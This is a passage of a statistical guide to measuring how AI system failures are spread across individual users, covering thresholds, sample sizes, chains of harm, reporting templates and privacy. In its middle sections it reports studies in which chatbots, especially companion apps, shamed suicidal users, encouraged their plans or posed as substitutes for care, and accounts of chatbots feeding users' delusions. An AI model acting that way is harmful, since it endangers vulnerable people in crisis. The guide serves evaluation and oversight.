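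Suppose we pick n users at random, measure each p_u exactly, and find nobody above the threshold. If 5% or more of all users were above it, the chance of this result would be at most 0.95^n. We therefore need

0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

or 59 users. The previous section used the same equation to show that 59 occasions without a failure put one user's p_u below 5%, but here each trial is a person. The size of the population makes no difference as long as it is large. If one of the sampled users is above the threshold, the claim requires 93 users, and if two are, it requires 124.

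A tester should usually plan for more than 59. If 1% of users are above the threshold, the claim is true, yet a sample of 59 has only a 55% chance of containing none of them. A tester who plans for 124 users and allows up to two breaches has an 87% chance of confirming the claim. (The tester must choose the plan in advance. Adding users after a bad result until the numbers work out would make false claims more likely.)

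Measuring each user's p_u exactly is unrealistic. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the tester accepts a user as below it only after 59 occasions without a failure. A user just above the threshold would still have nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the test needs 62 users instead of 59. The system must then succeed on all 3,658 occasions. Even if all 62 users had a p_u of 1%, well below the threshold, each would have a 45% chance of at least one failure, and the test would almost certainly reject the system.

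Allowing a few failures per user makes the test fairer but requires more occasions. It is usually more efficient to fit a distribution to everyone's results and find the upper 95% confidence limit for the tail fraction. If that limit is below 5%, the data support the claim. Methods that assume no shape for the distribution may need very long histories to bring the limit below 5%.

The sample must also be random and include people who gave up on the system. Even a correct claim doesn't show who the remaining 5% are. If 3% of users write in Welsh and the system fails all of them, the claim can still be true. A claim about Welsh speakers requires a separate sample of at least 59 of them.

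### Objections to thresholds

Any cut-off can seem arbitrary. Lowering the threshold from 3% to 2.9% raises C's tail fraction from 0% to 100%, though no user would notice a difference of 0.1 percentage points. The 10th percentile in Amazon-WILDS was also a convention and wasn't based on how much failures harm anyone.

Calculating the threshold from costs partly answers this objection, but costs are uncertain, so the analyst should repeat the comparison over a plausible range of thresholds. *Claw-Eval* (2026) does something similar for AI agents. It ranks models by the share of tasks they pass in all three attempts, counting a score of at least 0.75 as a pass, and then repeats the ranking with other pass marks. For pass marks between 0.70 and 0.80, the correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.89, so at most about one pair of models in 18 changed places. At 0.60, the correlation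 fell to 0.80, or about one pair in ten. If a ranking of systems by tail fraction changes within the plausible range, as it does for C and D between 2% and 5%, the report should show both results instead of naming a winner.

Severity is a harder problem. A user whose failures are all clumsy sentences may exceed the threshold, while another whose single failure exposed their medical records stays below it. The remedy is a separate threshold for each level of severity, using the p_u(s) defined earlier, with much lower limits for the serious levels. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) illustrates why one level isn't enough. It estimates how many errors at or above various severity scores to expect per million queries:

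| Severity score at least | Qwen3-Next-80B | SOLAR-10.7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 122,061 | 203,759 |
| 2.5 | 10,755 | 27,820 |
| 3.0 | 3,252 | 9,524 |
| 3.5 | 250 | 2,757 |

SOLAR has 1.7 times as many errors as Qwen at the lowest cut-off and 11 times as many at the highest one shown. The last row is much less certain than the others because the rates come from about 4,000 queries, so a single error adds 250 per million. Individual users would have even fewer errors, so there will often be enough serious failures to support a claim about a large group but not about the fraction of users in the tail.

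Thresholds also give developers a reason to concentrate on users who are just above the line. Take the earlier population, with 90% of users at 1%, 5% at 6% and 5% at 41%, and suppose the developer can afford only one of two improvements:

| | Now | Middle group falls from 6% to 4% | Worst group falls from 41% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users above 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 23.5% | 22.5% | 8% |
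| Average excess over 5% | 1.85 points | 1.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Failures prevented per 1,000 occasions | – | 1 | 15.5 |

Only the first improvement lowers the tail fraction, although the second prevents over 15 times as many failures if everyone uses the system equally. The worst-user mean and the average excess both improve more with the second. Reporting either one beside the tail fraction removes most of the incentive to work only on users whose failure rates are near the threshold.

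Measures of the tail can improve while results for users outside it get worse. On one dataset, Zhao and colleagues found that giving more weight to users with rare preferences raised accuracy for that group from 31.5% to 72.7%, but lowered it for everyone else from 78.8% to 76.4%. With their own method, accuracy reached 74.5% for users with rare preferences and stayed almost the same for everyone else.

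An analyst who has results for the same users before and after an update can count how many did better and how many did worse. Milletarì and Kundu made this comparison across tasks instead of users, using 104 banking-support tasks. Further training raised the average success rate from 48% to 62%. The observed rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28, but only 46 of these 97 changes were too large to attribute to chance.

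## Measuring the chance that a user is harmed

A failure often does no lasting damage, because the user notices the error or ignores the advice. Users can also come to harm after getting good answers. The chance that a system harms a user therefore differs from p_u, and estimating it requires evidence about what happens after the conversation, which developers seldom have.

### Four quantities in a chain

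Consider one user over a fixed period, such as a month. Let S mean that the user brings a risky situation to the system, such as suicidal thoughts or a decision about a large debt. Let B mean that the system responds badly, and H that the user then comes to harm. The chance of all three is a product of conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(S, B and H) = P(S) × P(B | S) × P(H | S and B)

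This product includes harm that would have happened anyway. To remove it, let H₀ mean that the same user would have come to harm even if the system had responded well:

extra harm = P(S) × P(B | S) × [P(H | S and B) − P(H₀ | S and B)]

Here is an invented service with a million users:

| | Share | Users |
|---|---|---|
| In a risky situation | 0.2% of all users | 2,000 |
| Receive a bad response | 10% of those 2,000 | 200 |
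| Come to harm | 5% of those 200 | 10 |
| Would have come to harm after a good response | 4% of those 200 | 8 |
| Net extra harm | 1% of those 200 | 2 |

A journalist could quote the first row and a company the last, and their figures would differ by a factor of a thousand.

Multiplying averages from separate studies can also underestimate harm, because the same people may face higher risks at several steps. Suppose half of the 2,000 users have a 2% chance of a bad response and a 1% chance of harm if they get one, while the other half have chances of 18% and 9%. The averages over users are still 10% and 5%, but about 16 people are harmed instead of the 10 calculated by multiplying those averages.

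The first step, P(S), depends on what counts as a risky situation. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that has collected almost 450 accounts of people who developed delusions while using chatbots. Its founder says that only about 5% of these conversations began with someone seeking therapy, so an analyst who counted only requests for emotional support as risky would miss most such cases. In some cases, the chatbot's replies may have contributed to the risk. The accounts can't be used to estimate a rate, because people choose whether to submit them and nobody knows how many others had similar conversations.

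### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known figures for the first step come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the maker of ChatGPT published in October of that year:

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
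| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures estimate prevalence, not failure rates, because they count someone whom ChatGPT guided to a doctor the same as someone whose delusion it encouraged. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users but gives no new prevalence figures. If the October share of 0.07% still applied, it would amount to about 630,000 people a week, though that number does not show how many of them received a bad response.

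The user and message columns are related by

share of messages = share of users × (flagged messages per flagged user / all messages per average user)

For psychosis and mania, the ratio in brackets is 0.01 / 0.07, or one-seventh. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, a flagged user would send about five flagged messages a week. This is only a rough estimate, because rounding in the published figures allows any ratio from about 1/15 to 1/4. The same division gives one-third for suicide, but that ratio isn't meaningful because the two columns use different definitions. The flagged messages include some from people who hint at suicidal thoughts without any explicit plan, and the 0.15% excludes those people.

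A weekly share doesn't measure how many people are affected over a longer period. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to about 3.6%, if they are different people each week.

OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false positives. If one message in 10,000 contains what the system is looking for, and the system wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other messages, it will produce about as many false alarms as correct detections.

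### Hard tests and live traffic

OpenAI published test scores for P(B | S), with more than 1,000 conversations in each test. The updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's standards in 92% of conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, compared with 27% for the previous version. The updated model complied in 91% of conversations about suicide and self-harm and 97% of those about emotional reliance.

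OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and says that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Multiplying 0.07% by the remaining 8%, which gives 0.0056%, therefore does not show what share of users ChatGPT fails in this way each week. The rate of bad responses is probably lower in ordinary use, but a user in a long crisis receives many responses, which raises the chance that at least one is bad.

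OpenAI also estimated that, in live traffic, responses that fell short of its standards became 65% less common in difficult mental-health conversations. That is smaller than the 89% reduction in the tests (from 73% to 8%). Without a starting rate, readers can't tell whether the 65% reduction was a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

A new model can score worse than its predecessor on a hard test but do better in live traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports an example. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 78.5% on the hard test of emotional reliance, down from its predecessor's 81.2%. In live traffic, where OpenAI gave the old and new models to different users, the new model did better, with high statistical confidence. The hard conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models, so an ordinary user's conversation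 may be quite different. OpenAI gives the direction of each live result but not the rates, and warns that most of the results have wide error bars.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the warning that error rates on its difficult tests do not represent average traffic. It also says that its results for users under 18 do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs. To estimate P(B | S), OpenAI or an auditor would need to judge a random sample of real conversations that show signs of distress, then report how many conversations they judged and how many users those came from.

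### When the judge knows the user's circumstances

A July 2026 conference paper by Kempermann and colleagues shows how much the second step depends on the user. The judge model's rating of the same answers fell from about 5 out of 7 for a generic user to about 3 for a highly vulnerable one.

Its questions were based on the kinds of advice people seek on Reddit about four health topics and four financial ones. For each topic, professionals described hypothetical clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, covering 14 facts such as income and debt. The high-vulnerability clients had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. On the health topics, the average rating fell by about a point, to 4 ("moderately safe"), even for clients of medium vulnerability.

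Kempermann and colleagues tested whether real users might get safer answers by explaining their situation. They asked 100 regular chatbot users per topic which of the 14 facts they would be most likely to mention, and ten professionals per topic which facts mattered most for safe advice. They then added the top one, three or five facts to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating from a judge that wasn't given the user's circumstances.

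Choosing the professionals' facts instead of the users' made no significant difference. For health topics, the two groups' top-five lists shared 4.5 facts on average, so users apparently know which facts are relevant. But the facts they type when they are worried may still differ from those they say they would disclose.

These ratings don't correspond to a single step of the chain. The judge considered both the likelihood and severity of harm, and the study defines safety by what happens when a user acts on the advice. A rating of 3 therefore combines the quality of the response with part of P(H | S and B), and leaves out the chance that the user ignores the advice. The profiles were also examples rather than a population sample, so an analyst would have to find out how many real users resemble each profile to convert the ratings into a share of users.

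### Companion chatbots in a simulated crisis

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) examine the second step for suicidal users. They tested four general assistants and two companion apps, which offer a character to befriend. They used three characters from one of the apps, Character.AI, which made eight chatbots in all. A language model played six personas at two stages of crisis: suicidal thoughts without a plan (ideation) and planning. Each chatbot had ten 20-turn conversations with each persona at each stage, for a total of 960 conversations.

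A judge model, GPT-5.4, looked for nine harmful behaviours, such as shaming the user, encouraging a plan, or presenting itself as a substitute for professional care. This table gives the average number of times it flagged one in each conversation:

| Persona | Companion apps, ideation | Companion apps, planning | General assistants, ideation | General assistants, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, 13 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
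| Boy, 17 | 11.6 | 18.3 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Man, 19 | 9.5 | 25.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Woman, 26 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Man, 42 | 9.5 | 17.4 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Widow, 68 | 11.2 | 29.2 | 6.8 | 7.7 |

The companion apps did worse than the general assistants for every persona at both stages. With the companion apps, the 26-year-old woman fared worst at ideation but best at planning, where the 68-year-old widow fared worst. An average over personas or stages would hide this reversal.

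The general assistants also differed greatly from one another. The share of conversations with five or more flags was 82.5% for Grok 4.3, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. If any flag counts as a failure, the rate rises to 48.3% for GPT-5.5 and 46.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. A tester shouldn't score only whether a chatbot notices the crisis. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, yet most of its conversations had five or more flags.

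Ten conversations are too few to estimate precisely how often one product fails with one persona. If three of the ten go badly, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If all ten do, the interval still extends down to 69%. Combining the personas gives 60 conversations per product at each stage. That is enough to show that Grok got worse between ideation, when 65% of its conversations had five or more flags, and planning, when all of them did. GPT-5.5's improvement from 23.3% to 10% is less certain. It is a drop from 14 conversations to six, and chance alone would produce a gap that large 5% to 9% of the time, depending on the test.

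More conversations would narrow these intervals, but the results would still cover only these six personas, who live in Singapore and often write in Singlish, its colloquial form of English. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours but did not check the judge's labels against the conversations. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge may favour some providers, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from the same company. They also note that the judge may react more strongly to the explicit language of the planning stage.

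The study doesn't measure P(S), because every simulated user was in crisis. It also can't measure P(H | S and B), because simulated users don't come to harm.

### What happens after a bad response

The conversations themselves contain some evidence about the third step. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations and evidence that this had happened in 0.048% (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%).

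Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that potential distortion becomes actual 63% of the time, but only if every actual case is also among the severe potential ones. People may also act on a false belief later without telling the chatbot, so conversations alone will miss some harm. The figures count conversations, so they don't show whether a few people had many such conversations or many people had one each.

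Researchers have to follow people over time to learn what happens later. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a role-play companion service and recruited 102 adults who had used similar services. The participants chatted with characters for a week, then stopped for a week, and completed a standard depression questionnaire at the start and after each week. The researchers divided them into four groups by their initial depression, loneliness and anxiety.

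Depression scores fell during the week of use in the two groups with the highest initial scores. In one of these, a "mild distress" group of ten people, scores rose again during the week without the chatbot. The paper gives a p-value of 0.040 for this rise, but its test statistic of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, so one of the two reported numbers is presumably a misprint.

Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because everyone used the chatbot. People who start with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time, whatever they do. The later rise could be a delayed effect of using the chatbot, the loss of something that was helping, or chance.

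The study's results are also a reason not to treat flagged content as a measure of harm. The healthiest group had the most stable mood, yet about 24% of its message pairs contained flagged material, mostly violence and harassment, compared with 6% to 11% in the other three groups. A violent scene in role-play may just be part of the story.

Whether a user is harmed also depends on other people, such as parents who receive an alert. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the non-profit Common Sense Media tested more than a dozen teenage ChatGPT accounts and found that alerts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders often arrived late or not at all. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after parents link their accounts, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media said some of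 the accounts had been linked for long enough. The test is too small to measure how often alerts fail for real families, though it can show that they sometimes do.

### Harm the system caused

The same article reports that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where ChatGPT suggested a break, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work, but many of those chats might have ended that soon anyway, since teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average. OpenAI could measure the suggestion's effect by withholding it from a random half of the eligible conversations and comparing the two halves.

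An estimate of how much harm a chatbot causes depends on what it is compared with. A trial that compares two versions of ChatGPT can't show whether either is better for users than a helpline or no chatbot at all.

Even a perfect randomised trial reveals only the average effect, and Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, explains why this can conceal people who are worse off. Suppose 10% of people come to harm whether or not they have access to a system. The average effect is zero. Both columns of this table, which describe 100 people, fit that result:

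| | Nobody affected | As many affected as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unharmed either way | 90 | 80 |
| Harmed either way | 10 | 0 |
| Harmed only with the system | 0 | 10 |
| Harmed only without it | 0 | 10 |

No trial can distinguish the two columns, however large it is, because each person either has the system or doesn't. Kallus calls the share of people harmed only with the system the fraction negatively affected. It can't be measured exactly except in special cases, but it has limits. If a is the share harmed without the system and b the share harmed with it, then

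lowest possible fraction = max(b − a, 0)

highest possible fraction = min(b, 1 − a)

Here the limits are 0 and 10%. The two extra cases in the invented service are also a net figure. Its bad responses might have harmed two people, or they might have harmed ten and spared eight others who would have come to harm after a good response.

Information about users can narrow the limits. Suppose half the people in the trial have a therapist. Among them, harm rises from 4% without the system to 12% with it, perhaps because some stop going to therapy. Among the rest, it falls from 16% to 8%. The overall rate is still 10% in both arms of the trial. The lower limit is now 8% for the first group and zero for the second. The average is 4%, so the system must have made at least 4% of people worse off.

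The upper limit is still 10%. When harm is uncommon in every group, the upper limit equals the share of people who come to harm while using the system, however finely the analyst divides them. So for rare harms, extra information is mainly useful for showing that some people must be worse off, and seldom rules out that many are.

Kallus applied this method to an experiment with unemployed people in France. Switching from private to public job counselling would have slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. The averages alone were consistent with the switch hurting nobody. Once the analysis used participants' recorded characteristics, the lower limit on the share of people harmed was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so the switch would have left some people jobless who would otherwise have found work. The method can't identify them, though Kallus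 suggests looking first at groups in which the average effect is negative.

Kallus's fraction counts outcomes, so it can be above zero even when the system changes nobody's risk. Suppose everyone has a 10% chance of harm with or without the system, and chance decides the two outcomes independently for each person. Then 9% of people (0.10 × 0.90) would be harmed with the system and unharmed without it. A per-user report describes users by their risks, so it should also estimate how much the system changes each kind of user's risk.

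For minor harms that recur, such as billing errors, a developer can measure that change directly by switching the same users at random between the system and its alternative, as long as the effects of one don't carry over to the other. Nobody can do this for a suicide or a lost home, so the analyst has to compare groups of similar people. Trials that compare groups have to be very large when harm is rare. A trial would need about 4.3 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 12 harmed users per 100,000. It would also be unethical to give responses that the developer believes are worse to people in crisis, so a trial can compare only versions that seem acceptable beforehand.

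## Writing the report and deciding whether the system is acceptable

Most people who rely on a per-user report will never see the logs behind it. They can check its figures only if the analyst explains what each one covers and how to reproduce it.

### What to include

| Item | What the analyst should state |
|---|---|
| Users | Who counts as a user, how the analyst sampled them, and whom the figures leave out |
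| Occasion | Where an occasion begins and ends, and what the system remembers between occasions |
| Failure | The standard and severity cutoff, who or what judged, and how often the judge makes mistakes |
| System | The exact versions of the model, prompt, tools and settings |
| Period | The dates, with any outages or updates between them |
| Occasions per user | The average number, and how it varies between users |
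| Averages | Both the user-weighted average and the pooled failure rate |
| Distribution | The estimated user distribution, the method behind it, and how many users had no failures, one failure and so on |
| Tail fraction | The share of users above the failure threshold, with an interval and the reason for the threshold |
| Averaging | Which conditions each p_u averages over, such as outages, wordings and repeated runs |

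*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, also calls for developers to state which results would confirm or rule out a dangerous capability, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. Both items suit per-user reports, and the analyst should write down the decision rule before seeing the results.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* fills in a similar template for self-driving cars that four companies tested in California from December 2017 to November 2019. It counts a failure as a disengagement, when the car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo recorded more disengagements than Zoox (224 compared with 58) but fewer per 1,000 miles (0.083 compared with 0.593). Under "limits", the paper lists that the analysis ignores differences between vehicles, which is the same problem as ignoring differences between users.

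### A short example

Here is a report on an imaginary bookkeeping assistant. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Users | 50,000 people used the assistant. The figures leave out 5,000 who brought fewer than ten tasks. The analyst sampled 1,000 of the other 45,000 at random, including people who had since stopped using it. |
| Occasion | One bookkeeping task, from the first request to the last message about it. The assistant keeps no memory between tasks. |
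| Failure | The user gets no result, or one with an error that needs correcting. Accountants judged all the sampled tasks. |
| System and period | Version 4.2, 1 March to 31 May, with no updates and one two-hour outage |
| Occasions per user | Ten, chosen at random from each person's tasks |
| User-weighted average | 10% (95% interval 9% to 11%) |
| Pooled failure rate | 8% (7% to 9%), weighting each person by their number of tasks |
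| People by number of failures | None: 495. One: 244. Two: 130. Three: 69. Four: 35. Five or more: 27. |
| Distribution | Beta(0.8, 7.2), fitted to these counts |
| Tail fraction above 30% | 5% (4% to 7%) |
| Averaging | Each person's own tasks and wording, the model's randomness, and the outage |
| Decision rule, set in February | Accept if the upper 95% limit on the tail fraction is below 10% |

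The upper limit is 7%, so the evidence supports acceptance for people who bring at least ten tasks. It doesn't show whether the system is acceptable for the other 5,000, some of whom may have stopped using the assistant because it failed at their tasks. The tail fraction for all 50,000 users is 4.5% if none of these 5,000 is above the threshold, and 14.5% if all of them are, which would break the rule. The company should judge some of these people's tasks before it applies the decision to everyone.

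### Zhao's customer-support example

Under Zhao's criterion for the billing-support service, the upper 95% confidence bound on the chance of a serious failure per conversation must be below 2.5%. In Zhao's invented results, the estimate of 1.8% is below that limit, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance.

For example, 12 serious failures in 667 independent conversations would give these figures. The upper bound is the true failure rate at which a test of this size would produce 12 or fewer failures only 5% of the time. At a true rate of 2.5%, that would happen about 15% of the time, which is too often to rule that rate out.

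The results also don't show that the service breaks the limit, because the same reasoning gives a lower bound of about 1.0% for the true rate. Until it has enough evidence to tell, the company could keep a human in the loop. With 25 serious failures in 1,400 conversations, the estimate would still be 1.8%, but the upper bound would fall just below 2.5%. If the true rate is 1.8%, a new test would need about 2,800 conversations to have an 80% chance of passing.

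These calculations assume the conversations are independent. If each customer contributed five, and outcomes for the same customer had a correlation of 0.1, the 667 conversations would give as much information as about 480 independent ones. The bound would then rise to about 3.2%. Zhao also wants the bound to allow for the judge's errors and uncertainty about the task mix.

### What a per-user criterion would add

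Although Zhao's criterion concerns only a group average, it puts a loose limit on how many customers can fare badly. If the user-weighted average is A, then

share of users with p_u of x or more ≤ A / x

because those users alone contribute at least x times their share to the average. If customers all have equally many conversations and the average is 2.5%, at most 5% of them can have a 50% chance of a serious failure each time.

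Suppose the company decides that 5% is too many and sets a limit of 2%. To check this, it judges two conversations, weeks apart, from each of 3,000 customers. The share of customers with two serious failures estimates the mean of p_u², and the same argument gives

share of users with p_u of x or more ≤ (mean of p_u²) / x²

Here are the expected results for two services with the same average:

| | Every customer at 1.8% | 3% of customers at 50%, the rest at 0.3% |
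|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Customers with two serious failures | 1 | 23 |
| Upper 95% limit on the share of customers at 50% or more | 0.6% | 4.3% |

With 6,000 conversations, both services would pass Zhao's test of the average, but only the service that treats everyone alike would pass the per-user test. The calculation assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it requires customers with at least two billing disputes, who may not be typical, and it misses anyone who left after the first failure.

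### When to test again

An acceptance decision applies to one version of the service, used in one way and judged by one standard. Zhao recommends setting a review date and listing the changes that would require an earlier review. Different changes invalidate different parts of the evidence:

| What changes | What to redo | What can usually stay |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt, tools, documents or filters | Tests of how often the system fails at each kind of task | The task mix and the failure standard |
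| Users or what they ask for | The task mix, plus tests of any new kinds of task | Failure rates for tasks already tested |
| Judge or failure standard | The labels on stored occasions | The occasions themselves |

The division isn't perfect, because people may bring different tasks to a better system.

When the formula for a score changes, comparing old and new scores can suggest that an agent has improved even though its behaviour is the same. For example, researchers at Princeton corrected a consistency score that had originally given zero to any task on which an agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Under the corrected formula, an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 on that task.

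Companies that buy access to a model may not hear about every change. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes organisations struggling to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. Regular small tests can catch large changes. Suppose a company runs 200 tasks a month on a system that normally fails on 2% of them, and investigates if it sees nine or more failures. It would raise a false alarm in about 2% of months. In any given month, it would almost certainly notice a rise to 10%, but would have only about a 15% chance of noticing a rise to 3%.

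Repeated testing also raises the chance of a wrong approval. If a service's failure rate is exactly at the limit, each test has up to a 5% chance of wrongly approving it, and over 12 independent monthly tests the chance of this happening at least once is up to 46%. Apparent trends need caution too. Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the data varied more than the simplest model allows, and after correcting for this, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* could not distinguish the trend from no change. It recommends continued monitoring instead of a claim of progress.

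### Privacy

To estimate how failures are spread across users, someone has to link several occasions to the same person, which an average doesn't require. This raises privacy problems even if nobody publishes a name. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity could help outsiders identify its user. They also note that companies may have no legal right to share logs containing personal data without consent, which makes outside checks harder.

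Failure rates for small groups can reveal private information about their members. If an employer reports that its assistant fails both Welsh speakers in one department whenever they ask about long-term sick leave, their colleagues learn something about their health. Withholding the figures for any group of fewer than ten people helps, but readers can sometimes recover them by subtraction. If a report shows that the assistant serves 40 of 500 employees badly, and that 37 of those 40 are among the 494 employees outside the hidden group, readers can work out that it serves three of the six people in the group badly.

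Analysts can often keep less data than they collect. The row of failure counts in the bookkeeping report is enough to fit the distribution, so the analyst could delete the names after counting. But then nobody could contact the people who had five or more failures or check whether failures cluster in time.

Averaging people's results together protects them, but it also hides the highest failure rates. If the bookkeeping company published only averages for random groups of ten people, the standard deviation of the published failure rates would be about 3 percentage points, compared with 10 for individuals. Hardly any group would have a failure rate above 30%, although 5% of people do.

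The alternative is to add random noise to each count. This is a common way to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what an organisation publishes. At a fairly strict setting (a privacy parameter of 0.1), 95% of the time the noise changes a count by no more than about 30. If 200 of 10,000 users have five or more failures, the published count will probably be between 170 and 230, which is still useful. But if six of the 300 users who write in a particular language have that many, the published count will be almost pure noise.

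Noise in each person's record is a bigger problem because it looks like a real difference between users. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 points to every observed failure rate in the bookkeeping data would raise the estimated standard deviation of p_u from 10 to 14.5 points. An analyst who knows the variance of the noise can subtract it, but the resulting estimate is less precise.

### What developers and researchers publish now

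Current practice falls well short of the checklist, even for ordinary averages. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt or a generation setting. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% margin about half the time. Reuel and colleagues propose tracing every score through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a subset of questions and a scoring rule, but they include no level for individual users.

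Princeton's agent reliability tracker is much more detailed. It rates 15 agents on two benchmarks with 12 measures, and Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times for the basic results. The tracker doesn't break its measures down by user. It also scores consistency separately from success, so agents with similar consistency scores can have very different success rates: one completes 28% of tasks and scores 0.76 for consistency, while another completes 80% and scores 0.77. Results for each task would be more useful to a particular customer, who could weight them by their own mix of tasks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends publishing how much results vary between runs of each task, along with worst outcomes and the spread of severity. That would reveal rare, serious failures, but not whether they keep happening to the same users.

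System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, mostly report results per request. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives safety scores by category and treats users under 18 as a single group. One of its tests covers repeated use by an attacker, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts to talk it out of its rules. OpenAI could score the model the same way for ordinary people who use it n times.

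The card also has a public change log, where OpenAI records that it corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark after finding a misconfigured test. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because the tests and judges change. A per-user report would need the same kind of record.

### The case for a simple average

A developer could reasonably object that an average takes less work to measure and is easier to explain. The bookkeeping analyst needed 10,000 judged tasks, but one task from each of 5,000 people would have estimated the user-weighted average just as precisely, without linking anyone's tasks together. An average also requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Extra measures also give developers more scores to game. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores without fixing the underlying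 failures could create a false sense of security.

These are good reasons to put the average first in every report, and sometimes a decision requires only the average. Suppose the rule is that no more than 5% of users may have a failure probability above 5%. By the inequality above, any system with a user-weighted average of 0.25% or less satisfies this rule, however unevenly the failures are spread across users. If the upper confidence bound on the average is below 0.25%, the analyst doesn't need to estimate anything else.

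The bookkeeping assistant's average failure rate is far too high for this shortcut. With an average of 10%, up to a third of its users could have a failure probability above 30%, while the company's limit is a tenth. Only the repeated tasks showed that the true share was about 5%. The shortcut also requires the user-weighted average, not the pooled rate.
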